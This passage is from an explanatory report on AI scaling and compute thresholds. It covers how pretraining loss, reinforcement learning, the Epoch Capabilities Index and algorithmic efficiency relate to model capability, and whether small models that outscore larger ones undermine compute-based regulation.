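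The ratio is so large partly because loss fell so slowly in the earlier period. Loss dropped by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and then almost stopped falling. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 came out nearly three years after GPT-4 with little difference in loss. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model. The trend line of 0.022 a year therefore covers one early drop and a long flat stretch, and few models have come out since the break.

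In *gw's Shortform*, the forum commenter gw (2026) explains the pattern without any new source of speed. In gw's account, OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with more computing power than it had been able to use before. Anthropic's figures lend this some support. Anthropic published its own loss curve in December, and according to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly. METR thinks part of the difference may be that Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies measure loss on different data, so only the trends can be compared, not the levels.

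None of this tests the link between compute and prediction error, because OpenAI's chart plots loss against date. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute in place of the date. Without it, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the fall in loss came from compute and how much from better methods. As a rough guide, Kaplan's 2020 exponent implies that reducing loss from 0.91 to 0.76 through compute alone would take about 37 times as much compute. A formula with a floor below which loss can't fall would require more, and the exponent may be different for code. But the gains that Patel and Han measured in small models multiply to about 44, so better methods could plausibly account for much of the fall.

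### Doubts about the measurement

The philosopher Toby Ord objects that OpenAI measured loss on code, which could fall faster than loss on text in general because developers now train their models on more code than before. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov checked whether the type of text matters, using 19 models with public weights. He measured the loss of the underlying pretrained models on web pages, on code and on a miscellaneous collection, all newer than the models' training data. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, and his conclusions about capability were much the same with each. This weakens Ord's objection but doesn't rule it out, because Ivanov tested none of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's code is a narrower sample than any of his three collections.

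Mowshowitz reports that Ord also suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, because OpenAI concedes that its sample of unseen code is small.

Mowshowitz also mentions tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer cuts the same code into 10% fewer tokens, each token holds more text and is harder to guess. A model that predicts the code as well as before would see its loss per token rise by 11%, from 0.91 to 1.01, which is more than the whole improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Measuring loss per character corrects for this, and Ivanov made a correction of this kind. If OpenAI did not, the new tokenizer could account for some of the flat stretch after GPT-4. It couldn't explain the fall in 2026, though, unless the tokenizer changed again.

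### Capability that loss does not show

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, contains the clearest evidence against treating loss as a measure of capability. Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws and now Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he points out that loss does not depend on RL.

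He compares loss with a capability index, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

oaoage labels the index AECI, apparently Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Both set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. On the original index, a gain of 5 points corresponded at launch to roughly a doubling of the length of task a model could complete, according to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. If the same held here, the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 would mean tasks about twenty times as long, with practically no change in loss.

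GPT-4o and o1 have identical losses, which is what one would expect if, as SemiAnalysis reported, OpenAI built both on the same pretrained model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits RL with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. The gain is smaller across Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which have almost the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o and scores 10 points higher, as the second link predicts. Neither model had the reasoning training that OpenAI gave o1 and o3. But o3 scores 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 despite having a higher loss. In these two comparisons, a lower loss went with a higher score only when the models' later training was broadly similar.

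RL does not affect these figures because developers measure the loss before RL begins. Measuring it afterwards would also show little change. Suppose a mathematical solution is 1,000 tokens long and success depends on choosing the right approach at one token near the start. After pretraining, the model chooses correctly 5% of the time. RL rewards successful attempts and raises this to 60%. If the model can carry out the rest correctly, it now solves the problem twelve times as often. The loss on a written copy of the solution falls only at that one token, by ln(0.60 / 0.05), or about 2.5, which is 0.0025 when averaged over 1,000 tokens. The effect would be smaller still on ordinary text, which contains few such choices. The loss could even rise, because RL rewards the model for succeeding at tasks rather than for imitating what people write.

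RL also teaches models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so they can try an approach, check it and start again. The loss does not capture this ability, because it measures how well a model predicts the next token in text written by others. Pachocki acknowledges in a post that such reasoning does not reduce perplexity, according to overfeed.news.

Pretraining still matters, because RL of this kind can only reward successes that occur. If the model in the example had never found the right approach, there would have been nothing to reinforce. A better pretrained model succeeds at more tasks at least occasionally, which gives RL more successes to reinforce. Raschka describes the model as acquiring knowledge in pretraining and learning to use it in the later stages.

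It is harder to say how much of the recent progress in AI is due to RL. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up at about the time developers expanded RL, but over the same few months models also began producing reasoning tokens and using more compute to answer questions. One of its four measures, based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. That benchmark allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL had not focused on such conditions, which would make the gains from RL less general than a single index implies.

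In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread begun in 2024, the commenter nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's progress on ECI became about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor, but only in late 2025. The commenter asks whether both companies simply got the same boost from large-scale RL at different times. Others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to its use of AI agents in its own research, and the trend lines alone aren't enough to decide between these explanations.

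Ivanov's study offers a way to measure the improvement in test scores that loss doesn't capture. It covers open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026, with 8 billion to about 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov predicted each model's ECI score from the loss of its pretrained version and the release date of the finished model. Together, these explained 90% of the variation in scores. At the same loss, a model released a year later scored 6.9 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over this period, so progress at a fixed loss was about half as fast as progress overall.

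The estimate is based on only 19 models, and the 90% measures how well the formula fits those same models, not how well it would forecast new ones. The 6.9 points include gains from RL and every other improvement after pretraining, such as better fine-tuning data. They may also include gains from training aimed at the benchmarks themselves, which Epoch AI says open-weight developers seem to do more aggressively. Every model in the sample was already a reasoning model, so the estimate leaves out the initial jump from models like GPT-4o to models like o1. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

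In 2026 the mismatch between loss and capability has reversed. OpenAI's loss has fallen much faster, but neither ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a matching acceleration. Techkoll describes an explanation that three METR researchers proposed in December. They think a model's test scores depend partly on how well it predicts each token and partly on how efficiently it uses many tokens to work through a problem. The balance between the two has varied over time in OpenAI's models, and both indices let models write at length. On this account, OpenAI's scores could climb from 2024 to 2025, even though loss barely moved, because its models got better at using long answers. In 2026 better prediction could have supplied more of the gain without making the total rise any faster. The explanation is still a hypothesis, which METR published as a preliminary research note.

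## How closely compute tracks capability across models

Training compute indicates capability across models from different makers and years when the models differ enormously in compute, as a university's model and Google's do. It is a weak guide among models with similar compute, because differences in method can matter more. A given amount of compute also yields a more capable model each year, so a threshold that lawmakers chose in 2023 corresponds to a stronger model in 2026.

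### Putting models on one scale

Comparing hundreds of models requires a measure of capability that covers all of them. A single benchmark isn't enough, because models often go from failing a test to nearly perfect scores within a few years, and scores near either extreme don't show which of two models is more capable. For example, OpenAI's first two language models, GPT and GPT-2, would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, even though GPT-2 was much more capable.

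Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this problem with a method similar to one used in educational testing, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is built the same way. Each model has a capability, Q. Each benchmark has a difficulty, d, and a slope, s. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(Q − d)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

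A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the known scores. An old model tested only on easy benchmarks and a new one tested only on hard benchmarks can go on the same scale if other models were tested on both kinds, because those models' results show how much harder the hard benchmarks are. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The ECI now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, and leaves out any model with fewer than four scores. Its zero point and units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

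The calculation uses only test scores, not compute, release date or developer. So if the index rises with compute, that relationship is not an artifact of the method, unless the compute figures were estimated from benchmark scores.

The index reduces capability to a single number, which loses some detail. Ho and colleagues found that it explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores within benchmarks that had more than 25 scores, and 81% within those that had more than 40. Anthropic's Claude models tended to do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. The index is also imprecise for individual models. In an Epoch AI table whose newest model is from December 2025, Llama 3.1 405B scores 128 and the 70-billion-parameter version scores 125. Their uncertainty ranges, 115 to 131 and 114 to 128, largely overlap, although Meta used six times as much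 compute for the larger model.

### How strong the link is

Ho and colleagues found that capability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on their scale and about 20 points apart on the ECI, so one of their units equals about 24 ECI points. The line fitted to all their models with known compute therefore rises about 12 ECI points for each tenfold increase in compute.

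Individual benchmarks show a similar pattern. In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain (2025) examined GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, and MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems. On GPQA Diamond, most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP did little better than guessing. Above that, scores rose by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, the gain was about 17 percentage points, but with much more scatter. On both tests, newer models beat older ones trained with the same compute. The analysis omits many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, because Epoch AI had no compute estimates for them.

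A slope does not show how much of the difference between models comes from compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured this with 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They calculated each model's compute as 6ND and took its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, adjusted for guessing. They then fitted the formula

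ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log10(C) + period + developer + remainder

where y is the score as a fraction. The period term captures improvements in method that reached the whole field, and the developer term captures what each company does better or worse than others. The remainder is whatever is peculiar to the model. With everything else equal, ten times the compute would raise a score from 30% to about 49%.

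In this sample, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores. The developer and the period together explain about 21%, and the remaining 47% is specific to individual models. The 32% is not a simple squared correlation, because when factors rise together, as compute and date do, the method splits the variation they share between them.

The makeup of the sample lowers the figure. The 770 models come from 211 base models, and most are fine-tuned variants. The study gives each variant the same compute as its base model, so compute can't explain why variants of the same base model perform differently. Among 122 models from ten major developers, compute explains 45% of the variation, which is probably the better figure for the companies regulators care about.

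Even models from the same developer and period differ a great deal in how much capability they get from their compute. Mertens and colleagues estimate that a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times the compute of one at the 90th percentile to perform as well. This gap reflects differences in skill, but also errors in the compute figures and specialisation, such as when a model tuned for mathematics takes a general test.

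The link looks weaker among large models. When Mertens and colleagues split the major developers' models into halves by compute, a tenfold increase in compute added 1.10 to the left side of the formula in the lower half but only 0.47 in the upper half. This may be because returns to compute diminish, but errors in compute estimates could also flatten the slope, and the study relies on a third party's guesses for large proprietary models. It also leaves out reasoning models, so it describes the field before large-scale RL.

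### Effective compute

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto had found in 2024, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, that about 100 public models fit one general scaling law, even though some families of models got much more out of their compute than others. Effective compute puts these differences into the formula. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, treat capability as a function of A × C, where A is algorithmic efficiency. If capability also rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, then

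Q = k(log C + log A) + constant

A developer can gain the same capability by using ten times the compute or by finding methods that make its compute ten times as effective, but a compute threshold measures only the amount of compute used.

How well C predicts Q depends on how much each part varies among the models in the comparison. If compute and efficiency vary independently, the share of the variance in capability that compute explains is

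Var(log C) / (Var(log C) + Var(log A))

Suppose efficiency has a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude. If compute has a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude, as it might across all models, it explains 2.25 / (2.25 + 0.25), or 90%, of the variance in capability. If compute's standard deviation is only 0.3, as it might be among frontier models, compute explains 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.25), or about 26%.

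The table below adds a middle case. It also shows the chance that, of two models picked at random, the one with more compute is more capable. The numbers are illustrative, not measured, and the last column assumes that compute and capability both follow bell curves.

| Spread of compute (orders of magnitude) | Variance that compute explains | Chance that the model with more compute is better |
|---|---|---|
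| 1.5 | 90% | 90% |
| 1.0 | 80% | 85% |
| 0.3 | 26% | 67% |

The slope k is the same in every row, so a tenfold increase in compute helps a frontier model as much as any other. But rivals at the frontier rarely differ in compute by a factor of ten, so differences in method often decide which is better. The same formula is therefore consistent with both a strong correlation across all models, which defenders of compute thresholds can cite, and a weak one among frontier models, which critics can cite.

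The assumed standard deviation of 0.5 is realistic. If efficiency follows a bell curve, the 41-fold gap that Mertens and colleagues found would correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.6. Errors in the compute figures would make the relationship between compute and capability look even weaker. With estimates typically off by a factor of 3, compute would appear to explain only about 7% of the variance in capability among the frontier models in the example.

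Correlations between benchmarks also depend on the range of models compared. Epoch AI found that a model's rank on one benchmark usually resembles its rank on another, with a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different subjects. But it warns that correlations are higher when the models span many years, because models released years apart differ in performance on almost any task. A correlation between compute and capability is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which range of models it covers.

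### Better methods arrive along with more compute

The example assumed that compute and efficiency vary independently. Over time they don't, because developers adopt better methods in the same years that they build larger clusters. A line through models from many years therefore credits compute with some of the gains from better methods. In a large sample,

fitted slope = k × (1 + Cov(log C, log A) / Var(log C))

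Suppose a developer uses four times as much compute each year and also triples its efficiency. Its effective compute grows twelvefold a year, or 1.08 orders of magnitude, but the compute axis of a capability chart includes only the fourfold growth, or 0.60 orders of magnitude. The fitted slope is therefore 1.8 times the true one. If ten times the compute actually adds 9 ECI points, the fitted line will show a gain of 16. Someone who used this line to predict the effect of capping compute would overestimate how much the cap would slow progress, because methods would keep improving.

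This problem affects a prominent claim in Mertens and colleagues' paper, that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. The figure comes from breaking down the scores of the best models from the first and last periods in the data, Meta's Llama 2 70B (released July 2023) and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (released February 2025). GPT-4.5 used an estimated 5,000 times as much compute. The claim is therefore not a result about rival models at the same date, though it sounds like one.

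The left side of the formula rose by 2.5 between the two models. The study attributes 2.9 of this to compute, 0.7 to progress across the field and 0.3 to differences between the developers. These add up to more than the actual rise, leaving a remainder of −1.3, which means that GPT-4.5 did worse than its compute would predict.

Starting from Llama 2 70B exaggerates the role of compute, because it was not the best model of its day. It scores 114 in Epoch AI's table, while GPT-4, released four months earlier, scores 126. Starting from GPT-4 would shrink the increase in compute without changing the estimated progress in methods across the field. The end point, GPT-4.5, is also doubtful because its compute is a third party's estimate. If that estimate is ten times too high, compute's contribution falls from 2.9 to 2.1 and the remainder rises to −0.5. Compute would still be the largest factor,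 as it was when Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the third-party estimates. The result is good evidence that huge increases in compute have driven progress over time, but it can't show which of two rival models from the same year will be better.

Comparing only models released in the same year avoids crediting compute for gains that came from later methods, but it also hides those gains. Suppose efficiency gains add 7 ECI points a year at any given level of compute, which is close to Ho and colleagues' estimate. If a typical model trained with 10^25 FLOP scores 130 in one year, a typical model with the same compute will score 137 the next year and 144 the year after. Separate charts for each year could show the same slope and equally close fits, so a researcher would have to overlay them to see the line move up.

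Progress in methods can also look unimportant in a sample that covers only a few years. Mertens and colleagues estimate that improvements across the field made compute 7.5 times as effective between early 2023 and late 2024, or about threefold a year. Yet these improvements explain only 3% to 10% of the variation in scores. The models in the sample came out within two and a half years of each other, while their compute varied more than a thousandfold.

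This upward movement matters more for a fixed threshold than the fit within any one year, because the threshold has to work across years. Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10^26 FLOP. According to the forum commenter backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Anthropic has since clarified that this figure includes RL and other later training. Another commenter in the thread points out that the strongest Claude models could still have used more, since Anthropic said only "most".

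### How fast efficiency rises

To separate the effect of methods from that of compute, Ho and colleagues first estimated k from families of models that share a training method. They had enough data for three of Meta's families, LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each. On average, capability rose by about 9.2 ECI points for each tenfold increase in compute. They then took the most capable models at each date and subtracted the part of their capability that compute accounts for at this rate. The remainder rose by about 7.1 points a year, equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(7.1 / 9.2), or about six, so each year reaching a given capability took about a sixth as much compute as the year before.

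They left out distilled models, whose totals omit the larger model's compute. With these included, the estimate is about fivefold.

The sixfold estimate is very uncertain, mainly because the slope appears in an exponent. A lower slope means that compute adds less capability, so methods must have added more, and each point they added is equivalent to more compute. The table shows how the result changes with the models used to estimate the slope. The slopes are converted to ECI points, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

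| Models used for the slope | ECI points per tenfold compute | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 10 | 5-fold (2 to 10) |
| Llama 2 | 11 | 4-fold (1 to 10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 7 | 20-fold (7 to 50) |
| All models together | 12 | 2.7-fold (1.1 to 6.5) |

The last row fits a single line to models from many years. The slope is steeper, as one would expect if gains from better methods are attributed to compute, and the estimated gain in efficiency is less than half the central figure. Ho and colleagues can't explain why Llama 3.1 gives such a different result from its predecessors. Across all three families, they put the yearly gain anywhere between 1-fold (no gain) and 50-fold.

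Estimates from other methods vary just as widely. Fitting compute and release date in a single regression produces a gain of about 20-fold a year, but Ho and colleagues trust this less because the two rise together. They also looked for later models that reached a similar capability with less compute, and found gains ranging from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) also looks at the models that reached a given capability with the least compute so far. It estimates that compute efficiency rose 16-fold to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025, including improvements after pretraining. Such estimates are sensitive to the first model in the series. If its developer used far more compute than necessary, the next efficient model looks like a larger advance than it was. Ho and colleagues mention that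 GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the compute. If that gain were repeated every month, compute would become 5^12, or 244 million, times as effective in a year.

MIRI's figure may still be useful for estimating how soon others can cheaply copy a new ability, because the first developers to achieve one often use more compute than they need. It is a poor guide to how fast methods improve at the frontier, for which Ho and colleagues' sixfold estimate is more relevant.

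The best models gained about 13 ECI points a year over the period that Ho and colleagues studied. By their central estimate, a little over half of this came from better methods and the rest from more compute. The share from methods could range from about two-fifths to three-quarters, depending on which slope in the table is right.

The compute figures mostly cover pretraining, so gains from RL and from letting a model reason for longer before it answers count here as better methods. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. At 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, the extra 8 points a year would otherwise have required nearly eight times as much compute every year. Part of the sixfold gain may therefore come from compute that the figures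 leave out.

### Experiments at small scale

An experiment can separate methods from compute more cleanly, because the researcher controls both. Patel and Han combined training recipes and datasets from different years, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 data or the reverse. The recipes range from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open research model. The earliest dataset, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The later datasets draw on much more of the web and are filtered more carefully, in some cases with a program trained to recognise text that improves a model.

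Each model was scored on ten fairly easy benchmarks, and runs were repeated to reduce noise. The 12-fold gain from data and the 3.7-fold gain from recipes, both at 10^19 FLOP, were largely independent. The sum of a data effect and a recipe effect explained 88% of the variation in scores, so the benefit of good data did not depend on having a modern recipe.

The combined 44-fold gain over six years is about 1.9-fold a year. Ho and colleagues' rate of sixfold a year would give more than 46,000-fold over the same period. Patel and Han tested only public methods and pretraining, while Ho and colleagues' estimate comes from finished models and includes companies' secret methods and reinforcement learning. Patel and Han's experiment also used a millionth of the European compute threshold.

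Patel and Han suspect that better data helps large models less because they have the capacity to absorb almost everything useful, whereas a small model needs carefully selected text. Aggressive filtering would also leave too little text to train a large model without repeating it many times. They expect better recipes to help large models more, because much of the research on model design went into making large training runs possible. For example, a technique that stops training from breaking down across thousands of chips may be of little use at 10^19 FLOP but essential at 10^26.

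In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether the gain from a method depends on scale. They trained models of up to 29 million parameters using either the older LSTM architecture or the Transformer, which nearly all current language models use. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss, which takes more compute with either architecture. Extending the trend to the largest compute budgets of 2017 gives a gap of about 77 times.

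Most of the smaller changes Gundlach and colleagues tested did not become more valuable with scale. As compute grew, a modern Transformer improved at nearly the same rate as one without several improvements made since 2017. Those improvements and the other small changes together gave less than a 10-fold gain. Patel and Han's 3.7-fold gain from recipes is consistent with this, since GPT-2 was already a Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues' results therefore give some reason to think that ordinary design improvements carry over to larger models, at least within the range tested. They did not test improvements in data, but they cite uncertain estimates that put the gain from these at 3-fold at most, well below Patel and Han's 12-fold.

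When a method's advantage grows with scale, A depends on C, and the formula no longer cleanly separates their contributions. If nobody had invented anything after the Transformer but compute budgets had kept growing, efficiency would have appeared to rise every year when measured against an LSTM of the same compute, but not when measured against the first Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that methods whose advantage grows with scale account for 88% of the efficiency gains that they could reconstruct up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. Developers with more compute would then also get more from each unit of it, which strengthens the link between compute and capability across developers with very different compute budgets, but much less across those with similar ones.

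## Smaller models that beat larger ones

Critics of compute thresholds often cite small AI models that outscore much larger ones. Many of these comparisons count parameters but ignore the amount of training data, so they don't show that the smaller model used less compute, and sometimes it used more. When a model does outscore one trained with more compute, it shows that compute can be misleading when comparing models from different developers (question 2). None of the cases below shows that more compute fails to improve a developer's models when its method stays the same (question 1), or that the most capable model of its day used less compute than its rivals (question 3).

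### Hooker's evidence

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) concludes that compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. Sara Hooker, who then headed the research lab of the AI company Cohere, accepts that the largest systems will probably keep growing in the short term, but she also sees small models improving rapidly without a matching increase in training compute.

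Her data come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models with downloadable weights. She took the best model with at most 13 billion parameters from each day's submissions. Over two years, the average score of these models rose from 38.59% to 77.15%. She also found that, over time, more and more models above 13 billion parameters scored lower than the best small model.

Hooker writes that Falcon 180B, a 2023 model from Abu Dhabi with 180 billion parameters, is "easily outperformed" by Llama 3 8B, Command R 35B and Gemma 27B. Hooker also cites Aya 23 8B, which beats BLOOM, a 2022 model from an international research collaboration, with only 4.5% of its parameters. Cohere, which made Command R and Aya 23, used the same examples in a briefing for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), and Hooker repeated them in a later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*.

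She credits the gains to three kinds of improvement. Developers remove duplicates and poor text from their data, so a model learns as much from fewer tokens. They add techniques after pretraining, such as fine-tuning on instructions, letting the model look up documents, or having it reason in steps. Many of these need little or no extra training compute. New architectures can also change how much a model gains from each operation.

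The growing number of beaten large models is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hooker compares the best small model with every large one. Suppose a leaderboard has 1,000 small models, scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, and the average large model scores two standard deviations higher than the average small one. The best small model will typically score about 3.2 standard deviations above the small models' average, which puts it ahead of almost 90% of the large models. The count also rises simply because people keep submitting models. The doubling of the best small models' scores is the stronger part of her case because it has less of this problem.

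### The reply from Heim and Koessler

In a reply the same year, Heim and Koessler wrote that Hooker's paper "lacks nuance" about the role of compute thresholds and misdescribes the laws that contain them. They object that Hooker judges the threshold as a measure of risk, when it is meant to pick out models for closer examination, but they don't deny that small models can beat large ones. They also expected the link between compute and capability to weaken gradually, and doubted that improvements after pretraining would let a model skip several generations of growth in compute.

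This reply works for large, outdated models like Falcon 180B, since a developer whose model is caught by the threshold can run some tests and find that it is harmless. But if the threshold misses a small model that has become dangerous, there may be no later test to correct the mistake, because the threshold determines which models get tested. The forecast about improvements after pretraining also looks wrong now, since RL made o3 more capable than GPT-4.5, a larger model.

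Heim and Koessler's argument therefore still depends on how often models win with much less compute. Three checks help in judging a reported case:

1. Did the winner use less training compute, or does it only have fewer parameters?
2. Did the two models come out at about the same time?
3. Did the winner learn from a larger model, or do well only on tests that resemble its training data?

### Fewer parameters can mean more compute

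The compute figures in the table come from applying the rule C = 6ND to developers' published parameter and token counts. For DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, N is the 37 billion parameters it uses for each token.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | July 2022 | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 |
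| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion (37 billion used) | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |

BLOOM has 22 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B, but Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 41 times as many tokens, so training the smaller model took almost twice as much compute. Llama 3 8B scores about 67% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25%, and BLOOM scores about 39%. Training compute therefore correctly predicts which of these two models performs better.

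Hoffmann's 2022 scaling law also correctly predicts that Llama 3 8B beats BLOOM, with a loss of 1.95 against 1.99, without assuming any improvement in data or methods. BLOOM was too large for the amount of text its developers trained it on.

Hooker's own example pairs BLOOM with Aya 23 8B, whose training compute is unknown because Cohere has not published how many tokens it was trained on. Cohere's briefing presents these pairs as evidence that compute does not equal capability, but it compares the models by their parameters. The gap between two models in parameters can be much larger than the gap in compute. Google's Gemma 2 27B has less than a sixth of Falcon 180B's parameters, but it used more than half as much compute because it was trained on 13 trillion tokens.

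The number of parameters was once a better guide to a model's capability. According to *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024), OpenAI's models grew from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3 and about 1.8 trillion in GPT-4. By the end of 2024, though, the leading models were about a tenth the size of GPT-4.

### Why developers train small models for so long

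A developer pays to train a model once but pays to run it every time someone uses it. Running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, so a smaller model is cheaper to use, but training it to match a larger one can take more compute. Under Hoffmann's formula, a model with 26 billion parameters trained on 2.3 trillion tokens would reach the same loss as Llama 3 8B with about 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, half of what Meta used. But it would take 52 billion operations per token to run, compared with 16 billion for Llama 3 8B. After about 10 trillion tokens of use, the compute saved by running the smaller model would equal the extra compute used to train it.

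Training a smaller model for longer to reach a given level of capability takes more compute, so it doesn't help a developer stay under a compute threshold. The extra training increases the FLOP count but not the parameter count.

Training a small model on more data also has limits. In Hoffmann's formula, more data doesn't reduce the part of the loss that comes from having too few parameters, so a model with 8 billion parameters can never get below a loss of 1.86, which is about what the formula gives for Llama 3.1 70B. Better methods can lower this limit. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) reports experiments with models of about 1 billion parameters trained on up to a trillion bytes of text. Models that read raw bytes started out worse than those that read ordinary tokens, but overtook them as compute increased and the token models levelled off.

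### Models from different years

Falcon 180B used about five times as much compute as Llama 3 8B, so this pair passes the first check. Hoffmann's formula predicts a lower loss for Falcon, 1.88 against 1.95.

Llama 3 8B matches Falcon 180B on most tasks, which is remarkable because Falcon has 22 times as many parameters. But it would be too strong to say that Llama easily outperforms Falcon overall. Falcon scores about 70% on MMLU, slightly more than Llama's 67% before fine-tuning. Llama is better at mathematics and coding, especially after Meta's fine-tuning.

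Llama 3 8B also came out seven months later. If compute becomes six times as effective each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, it becomes 2.8 times as effective in seven months. Their alternative estimates, from 2.7-fold to 20-fold a year, give a factor between 1.8 and 5.7. The later release could therefore account for much or all of the fivefold gap in compute.

The pair is still relevant to a regulator, because a fixed threshold has to work across years. But it is only one example of a trend that researchers have measured across many models, and it isn't separate evidence that compute is a poor guide among models from the same year.

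### Learning from a larger model

A small model can also gain from distillation. In one form, it learns to match the probabilities that a larger model, called the teacher, gives to every possible next token, rather than only learning to predict the actual next token. If the text continues with "car", the teacher might give "car" 60%, "vehicle" 25% and "banana" almost nothing. The small model then learns from a single example that "vehicle" would also fit.

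Storing the teacher's probabilities takes a lot of space, since a typical vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, so developers often keep only those for the most likely tokens. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* points out that a model reading bytes has only about 256 possibilities at each position, which cuts storage to about a fifth. A simpler form of distillation needs no probabilities. The teacher, which can be a rival developer's model, writes answers or whole documents, and the small model trains on them as it would on any other text.

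When a distilled model beats an older model trained with more compute, the result counts against compute as a predictor on question 2, because the distilled model's compute figure leaves out the teacher's training and so understates what the model can do. The result usually doesn't count against compute on question 3, because somebody had to train the teacher first and the teacher is normally the stronger model. But a regulator can take little reassurance from the larger teacher if anyone can download the student.

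### Training for the test

Developers know which tests people will use to compare their models, and many now prepare for them. They add exam-style questions to the pretraining data, or choose datasets by how much they raise test scores. This differs from cheating, where the test's own questions end up in the training data. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) measures the effect of this preparation.

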